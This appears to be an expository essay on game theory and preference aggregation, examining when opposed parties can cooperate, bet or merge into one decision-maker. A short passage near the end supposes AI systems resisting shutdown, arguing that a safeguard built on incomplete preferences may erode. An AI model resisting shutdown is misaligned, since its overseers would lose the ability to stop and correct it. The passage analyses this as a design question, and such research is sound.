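Both farmers would rather they both saved water than both pumped freely. But if Luis saves, Hana gets 3 by pumping and 2 by saving. If he pumps, she gets 1 by pumping and 0 by saving. So whatever he does, she does better by pumping, and the same is true for him. The only equilibrium is for both to pump freely.

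Hana and Luis have common ground and could both gain from cooperating, but when the time comes to act, neither has a reason to carry out the plan. A contract that a court would enforce could solve the problem. Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the general theory of cooperative games had assumed such commitment problems did not arise. He quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether the players can make firm commitments.

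Without a contract, the usual remedy is repetition. Sorin (2023), in a survey of Aumann's work, describes how players in a repeated game can deter cheating by threatening to hold down a cheater's payoff. Suppose Hana and Luis both save water until one of them pumps freely, after which both pump freely for good. Cheating brings a farmer 3 instead of 2 this season, but only 1 instead of 2 in every later season. A farmer therefore gains by cheating only if the expected number of later seasons is less than one. If there is always at least an even chance of another season, neither farmer gains by cheating.

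This remedy fails if the farmers know which season will be the last. Both will pump freely in that season, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Repetition doesn't help exact opponents either, because they have no mutual gain to protect.

### What a fight costs

Schelling thought that completely opposed interests would arise in a war of extermination, "otherwise not even in war". This is because both sides usually lose something by fighting. Suppose two states, East and West, both claim a province. Each cares only about the percentage of the province it gets, minus its own losses in any war. In a war, each would suffer losses equivalent to 20% of the province and have an even chance of taking all of it.

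| Outcome | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| East gets everything without a war | 100 | 0 |
| Each gets half without a war | 50 | 50 |
| West gets everything without a war | 0 | 100 |
| War | 30 | 30 |

If we leave out war, the two states are exactly opposed, since every percentage point that one gains, the other loses. But both would rather split the province equally than fight over it. Even if they couldn't divide it, both would rather toss a coin for it than fight, since a coin toss gives them the same chances as war without the losses.

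This argument works for any odds, as long as the two sides agree on the odds, both would suffer losses, and neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. If two states are each confident of victory, both may prefer to fight.

In 1980 Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former Marxist economist who had been Britain's defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but until he read Schelling's book he had assumed that these were separate from the conflict. East and West have a common interest because of their conflict, since the dispute over the province makes war possible and the prospect of war gives them both a reason to settle.

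The common interest doesn't determine where they settle. Any division that gives each state more than 30 per cent is better for both than war, and within that range they are exactly opposed again. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* describes Nash's model of bargaining with threats, in which each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then reach an efficient deal. Since the deal will be efficient whatever they threaten, a better threat can only win one side a larger share at the other's expense. The choice of threats is therefore completely adversarial, even though the negotiation as a whole benefits both sides.

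### Working together before tossing a coin

Even agents with incompatible goals may have useful work to do together. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, studied how software agents built by different designers could negotiate. In one example, two agents can move blocks between numbered slots on a table. One agent's goal is to have a certain block in slot 3, and the other's is to have it in slot 1. Both goals also include reversing a stack of two blocks in slot 4. An agent gets 12 for achieving its whole goal and nothing for achieving part of it, and loses 1 each time it picks up or puts down a block.

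Achieving the whole goal alone costs an agent 10. The agents could toss a coin for the right to do so, giving each an expected utility of ½ × (12 − 10), or 1. But most of that cost comes from reversing the stack, which they can do together for only 2 each if each picks up one block and they put them down in the opposite order. They can do this first and then toss the coin, and the winner then moves the disputed block at a further cost of 2.

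Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal. They give each agent's expected utility as 4, but that figure leaves out the loser's work on the stack. Their general formula gives ½ × (12 − 2) − 2, or 3, which is still three times the expected utility of tossing the coin immediately.

The deal can be worthwhile even when neither agent would act alone. If the goal were worth only 8 to each agent, achieving it alone would leave either agent worse off, but the semi-cooperative deal would still give each an expected utility of 1.

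The coin is fair because Zlotkin and Rosenschein, following Nash, favour agreements that maximise the product of the two agents' utilities. If the agents toss the coin immediately and one of them wins with probability *p*, this product is *p*(1 − *p*) times a fixed number, so it is largest when *p* is ½. An agent whose goal is met at the start is an exception, because it has nothing to gain from a coin toss and will let the talks fail.

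In another of their examples, the agents could achieve both goals but prefer a gamble that guarantees one of them will fail. Each goal is worth 26, and achieving both would cost each agent 24 on average, for a gain of 2. If the agents instead cooperate on the part that both goals share, at a cost of 4 each, they can then toss a coin to decide whose goal to finish. The winner spends another 10 and comes out 12 ahead, while the loser is down 4, so each expects to gain 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a borderline case, which arises only because the goals are worth so little relative to their cost.

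Semi-cooperative deals also need a way to hold the loser to the result. In the first example, the agent that loses the toss could still pay 2 to put the disputed block in its own slot and collect 12. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this problem by assuming that designers build agents to keep public commitments, and that someone can enforce those commitments if necessary.

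## Opponents who agree because they disagree about the facts

Exactly opposed agents never both prefer the same lottery, but this is only because a lottery's probabilities are known. People usually have to estimate probabilities themselves, and if their estimates differ enough, even exact opponents can willingly take part in the same act.

Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a bet on Saturday's weather. If it rains, Bob pays Ann $1, and if it stays dry, she pays him $1. Each cares only about their own money and values each extra dollar equally.

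| | Rain | Dry | Own estimate of the chance of rain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 |

The two bettors' interests are exactly opposed, because whatever one wins, the other loses. But each expects to gain 0.6 by betting and nothing by not betting, so both agree to bet.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example. Two gentlemen have arranged to duel the next morning, and each is still free to call it off. For each, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and both prefer to fight.

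Economists call this spurious unanimity, a term from Philippe Mongin. The gentlemen disagree about which outcome is better and about which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out, so both agree to the duel. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that society should not treat this agreement as a reason in the duel's favour, but they don't argue that the duel should not take place.

The duellists rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, but their interests are not completely opposed. If they agreed that each had an even chance of winning, the duel would be worth −2 to each, and both would prefer not to fight. So they do have common ground, but it is a reason not to duel.

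Opponents can also agree on a rule because they disagree about the facts. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to pass an amendment and others want to reject it. Each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. When someone proposes a two-thirds rule for the decision, both camps support it because each expects to win.

### Whether the bet refutes the argument

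Ann and Bob follow a joint plan, each because their own preferences favour it, so the first two steps of the argument for common ground hold. The third step, that some available outcome must be better for both parties than no agreement, is false here. The bet has two possible outcomes, and each is better than no bet for only one of Ann and Bob. No lottery over the two outcomes is better for both either, since any chance of rain above one half favours Ann and any chance below it favours Bob.

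So the argument also needs the premise that the parties agree about how likely the plan is to lead to each outcome. The plan is then a lottery that both prefer to no agreement, and the conclusion follows. If they disagree about those likelihoods, they can act together with no common ground in their values.

The conclusion would hold if we counted "bet" and "don't bet" as a pair of options that Ann and Bob rank the same way, but common ground would then mean only that both are willing to take part. We would learn nothing from the argument about what they value.

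The bet is still an odd sort of cooperation, because it depends on a mistake. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) compare betting with ordinary trade. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they both gain by swapping, and neither is wrong, because tastes cannot be wrong. But if two people bet on whether the price of oil will be above $100 because one puts the probability at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, at least one of them must be wrong. The economists concede that nobody knows an objective way to measure such a probability, but they think people can sensibly argue about which estimates are reasonable.

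They propose a test for whether a deal is more than a bet. A deal passes if there is some single belief that would make all the parties want it if they all held that belief, even if none of them actually does. In their example, a start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose its initial $1 million if it fails. The founder, Agnes, puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3, but he will provide the $1 million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million, or $800,000. The deal passes because it would suit both of them if they shared either's estimate.

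The duel fails the test because no shared belief would make both gentlemen want to fight. The first wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if the first's chance is below 1/6. Any deal between exact opponents also fails, because under a shared belief, anything that raises one's expected utility lowers the other's. They can both want a deal only if their beliefs differ.

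### What opponents can learn from each other's agreement

Such a deal may fall apart once the parties think about why the other is willing to make it. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot openly hold different ones later, even if they have received different information. He assumed two things:

- The two have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
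- Their present probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Suppose both assumptions held for Ann and Bob. Take the narrowest fact about the world that is common knowledge between them. It covers several situations that Ann's information could tell apart, but in every one she would put the chance of rain at 0.8, because otherwise her estimate would not be common knowledge. The average over these situations is therefore also 0.8, so the common prior must give rain a chance of 0.8, given that fact. The same reasoning applied to Bob's estimate gives 0.2. One prior can't give both answers, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

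Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. An example adapted from Aumann uses four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. One player is told only whether the card drawn is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. The other is told only whether it is card 4. Card 1 is drawn, so the first player knows it is 1 or 2, and the second knows it is 1, 2 or 3. Asked for the probability that the card is 1 or 4, the first answers 1/2 and the second answers 1/3, and each can work out the other's answer. But the second player can't rule out card 3, and if the card were 3, the first player would not know whether the second's answer was 1/3 or 1. Their estimates are therefore not common knowledge, and they can continue to differ.

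People who put money on a bet needn't reveal their exact estimates. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that their willingness to bet can be enough. Their theorem has four conditions:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before any private news arrives, the traders have already made every trade that could benefit them all.
- They agree about how to interpret the news, although they may disagree about how likely the underlying event was to begin with.
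- It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is possible and that every trader is willing to make it.

Under these conditions, private news cannot give the traders a reason to trade. At best they are all indifferent to trading, and if they are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade at all. If someone offers you a bet because of private news, the offer is evidence that you should turn it down. Milgrom and Stokey report that a colleague named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

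They illustrate this with a one-dollar bet between two traders who share a prior. The first wins if an event happens and the second wins if it doesn't. There are five possible signals, but neither trader can tell all of them apart.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and the event | Chance of this signal and no event | What the first trader learns | What the second trader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
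| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. The first trader knows it is 3 or 4, which makes the chance of the event 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. The second knows it is 2 or 3, which makes the chance of no event 2/3. If neither reasons further, both accept.

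Now suppose each trader also considers what the other's willingness to bet reveals. The second trader would refuse the bet after signal 1, because the event would then be very likely. So if the first trader learns "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2, and the first will probably lose. The first trader should therefore refuse after learning "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, the second should refuse after learning "4 or 5". Both would still accept only after signal 3, when the chances are even. Neither then expects to gain, so any dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

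This reply doesn't rule out a bet between Ann and Bob if they start from different priors. Each can then hear the other's estimate, learn nothing from it and still want to bet. *Belief consistency and trade consistency* (Lehrer and Samet, 2014) reviews a series of results showing that, when the number of possible states is finite, a bet that gives every party a positive expected gain in every state exists if and only if the parties have no common prior.

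The same difference in beliefs lets an outsider profit from both parties. Suppose a bookmaker arranges the bet between Ann and Bob and charges each of them 30 cents. Ann now wins 70 cents if it rains and loses $1.30 if it doesn't, while Bob wins 70 cents if it doesn't rain and loses $1.30 if it does. Each still expects to gain 30 cents, but the bookmaker makes 60 cents whether or not it rains.

How often people share a prior therefore matters. John Harsanyi argued that people who had always had the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. But he didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of bias. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that the large volume of trade in financial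 markets shows how much differences in belief matter in practice.

### Spurious agreement between people with the same beliefs

People with identical beliefs can still reach spurious unanimity if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians comparing a reform with the status quo. The reform's effects depend on which of two states the world is in.

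| | Politician A | Politician B |
|---|---|---|
| Reform, first state | 30 | −70 |
| Reform, second state | −70 | 30 |
| Status quo, either state | 0 | 0 |

Both politicians think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. They judge one policy at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in that range.

At a probability of 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70, or 10, to politician A. At 0.2, it is worth 10 to politician B. So neither accepts that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. But A reaches this shared view by considering high probabilities and B by considering low ones. At any single probability in the range, their expected utilities average −20, which is worse than the status quo.

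These politicians are not exactly opposed, because their utilities sum to −40 under the reform in both states and to 0 under the status quo. Both would prefer the status quo if they thought the two states equally likely. But their agreement doesn't depend on this common ground. If each −70 were −30, they would be exactly opposed, and both would still deny that the status quo was at least as good as the reform.

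This agreement is also weaker than the duellists'. Neither politician prefers the reform, since for each of them it could be much worse than the status quo. They have agreed only to withhold a judgment, which gives neither a reason to help carry out the reform. The example shows that a shared set of beliefs doesn't rule out spurious unanimity, but it isn't a new case of opponents cooperating.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicted better

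People whose beliefs continue to differ can build bets into a long-term plan they make together. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) study two parties who set up a machine or an institution to act for them both. Both papers examine which policies are Pareto-optimal when each party judges by its own beliefs, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

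In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer the second policy.

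A robot that gave fixed weights to their utilities could not follow this policy. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving her the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to him scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20. None of these scores depends on the colour, so the robot can use the colour only to break ties, and Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking ties gives both parties 27.

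According to their theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy must instead maximise, at each step,

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *EU*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *EU*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of everything observed so far under each party's beliefs, and *EU*₁ and *EU*₂ are the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of ½ and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9, or 0.45, and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1, or 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. After a second, independent observation that Alice had also predicted with 90 per cent confidence and Bob with 10 per cent, her weight would be 81 times his.

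The calculation resembles how a rational person learns which of two forecasters to trust. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) gives a thought experiment in which an expert assigns a disease outbreak a probability of only 0.1. When the outbreak happens, the expert loses credibility, so a listener gives less weight to that expert's opinion of how severe it is. Critch and Russell's robot instead gives less weight to what the worse forecaster wants. Bob loses cake because he accepted those terms when he expected to win, not because a bad prediction about the cake's colour shows that he deserves less. Critch points out that under any other arrangement, the two would have passed up a bet that both found attractive.

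Exact opponents could use such a policy too. If nobody could cut the cake, Alice and Bob would be exactly opposed over who gets it, and a coin toss would give each an expected utility of 15. Both would still prefer that the colour determine who gets it.

The policy for the divisible cake fails the test of a single shared belief, because Alice would prefer it to equal halves only if the chance of a red cake were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. Whether this matters depends on what the policy is for. Critch and Russell want to make sharing a system more attractive than building rival ones, especially for nations that might otherwise race to develop powerful AI, and for that purpose it is each side's own expectations that matter. But the agreement gives an outsider less reason to conclude that the policy is good for both parties.

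The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. Critch considers this unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. She would want to learn from him, and might give up some control over the machine in exchange for his information. If they ended up with the same beliefs, their weights would stay fixed and they would have nothing left to bet on.

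Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee that both will sign. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would do better to refuse it. Even if both sign, whoever predicts badly must later accept a policy that increasingly favours the other, much like the agent that loses the coin toss in a semi-cooperative deal.

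## Combining conflicting utilities in one decision-maker

Two parties can avoid negotiating over every decision by letting a single decision-maker act on a combination of their utility functions. A trustee who manages money for two heirs does something like this, and on some accounts a person with conflicting desires does too. Once the decision-maker is in place, the parties no longer need to agree about anything, but the decision-maker may be unable to serve them both.

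### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about how such a decision-maker must combine utilities. It concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, and it assumes that the individuals and the decision-maker all meet the four conditions on preferences. It also assumes Pareto indifference: whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the decision-maker is too. The decision-maker's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions,

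*u*₀ = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*

where the constant *c* has no effect on choices.

If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, they must be equally good for the decision-maker, so its utility for a lottery depends only on the individuals' utilities for it. Mixing two lotteries in any proportions averages everyone's expected utilities, including the decision-maker's, in those proportions. The decision-maker's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form always preserve averages. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied several other proofs.

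Pareto indifference doesn't fix the signs of the weights. A spiteful decision-maker who always wants the opposite of what Vera wants is indifferent whenever she is, so the condition allows her weight to be negative. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, showed in a general setting that stronger unanimity conditions restrict the signs. Two such conditions matter here:

- Pareto preference: if every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the decision-maker. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the theorem, this allows us to choose weights that are all zero or positive.
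- Strong Pareto: in addition, if at least one individual strictly prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the decision-maker strictly prefers the first. D’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, note that all the weights are then positive.

The weights also act as an exchange rate between people. Since the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, doubling Vera's figures and halving her weight changes nothing. The theorem doesn't determine which exchange rate to use. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers this problem for agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate. He shows that they can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. He favours deriving the weights from a bargaining solution such as Nash's. He objects to rescaling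 everyone's utilities to the same variance and adding them up, because this can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no compromise.

### Opposite utilities cancel

If one individual's utility is *u* and the other's is −*u*, the weighted sum is

*w*₁*u* + *w*₂(−*u*) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*u*

The decision-maker sides entirely with the first individual if *w*₁ is larger and entirely with the second if *w*₂ is larger. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all options. The table shows the results of three pairs of weights for Vera and Tom, who are exactly opposed.

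| Outcome | Vera | Tom | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tree | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Prune it | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Fell it | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

No weights make pruning the best option. Equal weights don't produce a compromise either, since they leave the decision-maker indifferent between the options, and it may then fell the tree just because the saw happened to be out. If Tom is instead fairly content with pruning, with utilities of 0, 8 and 10, and the two weights add up to one, pruning scores highest whenever Vera's weight is between 1/4 and 2/3.

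A positive weight doesn't protect an exact opponent. If Vera's weight is 2 and Tom's is 1, the three outcomes score 20, 16 and 10, which is Vera's utility plus ten, so the decision-maker ranks them as Vera does and would do the same if Tom's weight were zero. The decision-maker still respects Strong Pareto, but only because that condition applies when one party wants a change and the other doesn't mind, which never happens between exact opponents.

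With three or more individuals, utilities can cancel even if no two are exactly opposed. Suppose three siblings inherit one house, and each cares only about their own chance of getting it. Any two of them would rather toss a coin for the house than let the third have it, so every pair has common ground. But if each sibling's utility is 1 for getting the house and 0 otherwise, the three utilities always add up to 1, so a decision-maker that weights them equally doesn't care which sibling gets it.

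### Minimal agreement and diversity

Two conditions in this literature describe how much the individuals' preferences overlap and how much they vary. Kurata and Nakamura define versions of both:

- Minimal agreement, or common ground: all the individuals strictly rank at least one pair of options the same way.
- Diversity: for each individual, there is a pair of options between which that individual has a strict preference and all the others are indifferent.

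Diversity fails if one person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Two people with exactly opposite preferences violate it because each one's utility is the other's with a weight of −1, so whenever one is indifferent, the other is too. They also violate minimal agreement because they never both strictly prefer one option to another.

Minimal agreement prevents the individuals' utilities from cancelling out completely. If everyone prefers X to Y, so does any decision-maker with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and it therefore can't be indifferent to everything. Without minimal agreement, some such set of weights makes the utilities cancel completely, as equal weights do for the three siblings. Minimal agreement also matters when the individuals can't compare every pair of options. Danan and colleagues represent such a person by a set of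 utility functions, and minimal agreement is one of the conditions that guarantee an exact weighted sum in their theorem. Without that guarantee, there might be only a series of sums that come ever closer.

Diversity, which d'Aspremont and Mongin call Independent Prospects, makes the weights unique, apart from a common scale. When Tom is fairly content with pruning, a decision-maker that values keeping the tree at 5, pruning it at 7 and felling it at 5 must give him and Vera equal weight. When he is exactly opposed to her, a decision-maker that ranks everything as she does might give him no weight, half her weight or 99 per cent of it, and an observer couldn't tell which from its decisions alone.

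Diversity implies minimal agreement. Under diversity, each individual has a preference between some pair of options to which everyone else is indifferent. If one lottery gives equal chances to the preferred option from each pair, and a second gives equal chances to the other options, every individual prefers the first lottery, because they are indifferent within every pair but their own. The converse is false, because two people with identical preferences agree about everything, but neither has a preference between options to which the other is indifferent.

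### When the conditions hold only roughly

A real decision-maker might not always respect unanimity. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows it to go against a unanimous ranking by up to a fixed amount ε, measured in its own utility. He proves that some weighted sum with nonnegative weights is then within ε/2 of the decision-maker's utility for every lottery, and that the converse holds.

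This lets exact opponents compromise slightly. Suppose a decision-maker adopts Vera's utilities but adds 1 for pruning, so that keeping, pruning and felling the tree are worth 10, 7 and 0. Vera and Tom are both indifferent between pruning and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of keeping the tree and a 40 per cent chance of felling it. The decision-maker values pruning at 7 and the lottery at 6, so ε is 1. Adding ½ to each of Vera's utilities gives 10.5, 6.5 and 0.5, each of which differs from the decision-maker's utility by ½.

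The bonus makes no difference here, because keeping the tree still scores highest. It matters only if the weights nearly cancel. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 4 subtracted from every score, the outcomes are worth 2, 1.2 and 0. A bonus of 1 raises pruning to 2.2 and makes it the best option. But this bonus is almost half the distance between the decision-maker's best and worst outcomes, so it is no longer a small exception to unanimity.

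Nascimento adapts an example from John Weymark in which two individuals have opposite preferences. They disagree about the first of three outcomes, and both are indifferent between the second and third. A decision-maker who cares only about getting the third outcome violates Pareto indifference as badly as possible, and no weighted sum of the individuals' utilities approximates its utility better than a constant does. If a decision-maker instead values the outcomes at 0, 0.8 and 1, its utility is never more than 0.1 away from a function that serves only the second individual.

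Nascimento also considers individuals who differ in both tastes and beliefs. Philippe Mongin had shown that, if the tastes and beliefs are varied enough, the exact Pareto condition forces the decision-maker to adopt one person's tastes and one person's probabilities. Nascimento shows that if everyone's tastes are within ε/2 of the first person's, the decision-maker can combine the first person's tastes with an average of everyone's probabilities and still have a utility that is approximately a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The first person's tastes still prevail, which matters little when everyone's are so similar, but the result doesn't help people whose tastes are directly opposed.

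### A committee whose members all have vetoes

A decision-maker can also avoid choosing weights by acting only when all its parts consent. In *Why Subagents?*, the researcher John Wentworth describes a committee that chooses pizza toppings. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will add either topping to a plain pizza, or the second topping to a pizza that has one, but they won't swap one topping for the other.

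The committee keeps whichever topping it has. It isn't indifferent between the two, since an indifferent agent would be willing to swap in either direction. Its preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But they contain no cycles, so nobody can charge it for a series of swaps that ends with the topping it started with. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options.

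He suggests that human behaviour may resemble the choices of such a committee, partly because what people want often depends on how they got to where they are. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. One reader of the essay added that a mind need not be unanimous, since only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision have to consent. The enraged man fits the model only with an amendment like this, because the friendship would survive if his calmer self had a working veto.

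If Vera and Tom have exactly opposite preferences, they are permanently deadlocked, because any change that helps one hurts the other, who vetoes it. They will never agree to fell a standing tree, prune it or toss a coin over it, or to plant a new one if only a stump is left. The deadlock therefore gives a complete victory to whoever prefers things as they are.

The committee is the extreme case of a more general rule. Danan and colleagues show that if the individuals can compare all options but the decision-maker can't, the decision-maker can be described by a set of different weightings. It ranks one option at least as high as another only if every weighting in the set does. The committee in effect uses every weighting that gives nobody a negative weight. A decision-maker that used only weights between 0.3 and 0.6 for Vera would leave fewer pairs of options unranked, and it would always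 choose pruning if Tom were fairly content with it. But when Tom is exactly opposed to Vera, each weighting produces her ranking, his ranking or a tie between all options. Narrowing the range can then end the deadlock only by adopting one person's ranking or by treating all options as equal.

### Contracts that give up vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of a committee have a reason to sign away some of their vetoes until the whole committee acts on a single utility function. Wentworth had changed his mind about his earlier essay. The two make themselves the parties to the pizza contract, with these utilities:

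| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Two agents who share a pizza receive a few random offers to exchange it for another. Without a contract, they accept only if both prefer the new one. No utility function describes their choices. They have no joint preference between mushroom and anchovy or between anchovy and pepperoni. If having no joint preference meant equal utility, all three toppings would have the same utility, but both agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

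The contract lets some mushroom pizzas become anchovy, which David wants, and some anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, which John wants. Whether both gain depends on how often each exchange happens. Suppose they could exchange mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 40 others. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 on each of the 20 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 40, leaving him no better off, while John would gain 60 in total.

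So they randomise. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one half. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the net effect is that 20 mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni. David and John each gain 20 on their own scales.

Wentworth and Lorell say a committee has strongly incomplete preferences if it prefers some option B to an option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. They argue that such a committee can always find a contract that shifts some probability from A to B and leaves the chance of C unchanged. They also argue that a committee whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already behaves as if it maximised a utility function.

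The contract between David and John depends on their shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom. They also agree that sausage is best and cheese is worst, but the contract doesn't depend on that common ground. If the pizzeria sold only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, the same exchange of vetoes would still benefit both. If it sold only pepperoni and anchovy, David would want anchovy and John would want pepperoni, so their preferences would be exactly opposed and they would have nothing to exchange.

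Two members with exactly opposite preferences never both prefer one option to another, so together they are never strongly incomplete. By Wentworth and Lorell's definitions, the pair therefore counts as a utility maximiser, but its utility function gives every option the same number, as the cancelled sum did. Under these definitions, a maximiser can also refuse every swap between options of equal utility, so a committee can be permanently deadlocked and still count as having a utility function.

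The test can miss a mutual gain if the list of options leaves out lotteries. Vera and the Tom who is fairly content with pruning look like exact opposites when the only options are keeping, pruning and felling the tree. But both prefer pruning to an even chance of keeping or felling, and they disagree about whether keeping the tree is better or worse than either of these. With that lottery included, their preferences are strongly incomplete, and a contract could help them. Once lotteries count as options, the same is true of any two parties who each care about something and are neither exactly opposed nor in full agreement. The argument for contracts therefore requires some common ground, but only a little.

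The contract also relies on the parties keeping their word, and John's concession leaves him worse off every time a mushroom pizza becomes anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell list other difficulties. Their parties look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The parties must also agree about which offers are likely, or they may find no acceptable probabilities, although they could then make bets instead. Finally, they must bargain over which contract to sign, and they keep their vetoes if they can't agree.

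If the argument is right, it applies to markets and AI systems as well as to the pizza example. Most economists deny that a real market acts on one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if it doesn't, anyone who can arrange the missing contracts should be able to make money by doing so. They were also responding to Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. If a system's parts have a reason to complete its preferences, that safeguard may not last.

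### Merging or forming a coalition

Even parties who could merge into one utility maximiser may not want to. Suppose a storm brings the tree down, and Vera and Tom appoint an agent to divide the 100 logs. Each values logs in proportion to their number. Since the total is fixed, their interests are again exactly opposed, and the agent will either give everything to one of them or be indifferent between all the possible divisions.

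Harsanyi's theorem prevents the agent from valuing an even split for its own sake, even if they want it to. Both are indifferent between having 50 logs each and tossing a coin for all 100, so under Pareto indifference the agent must be indifferent too. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the same weights apply in every state of the world, so the agent can't give extra weight to whoever lost last time. It also can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs.

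One response is to give up independence, the condition that makes a lottery worth the average of its prizes. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites Scott Garrabrant's arguments that the outcome of a bargain between agents need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Ngo proposes treating an agent as a coalition of goals that bargain with each other and keep their separate interests. His examples include the United States, which has balanced states' rights against the benefits of central power, and a person who respects the wishes of their younger selves.

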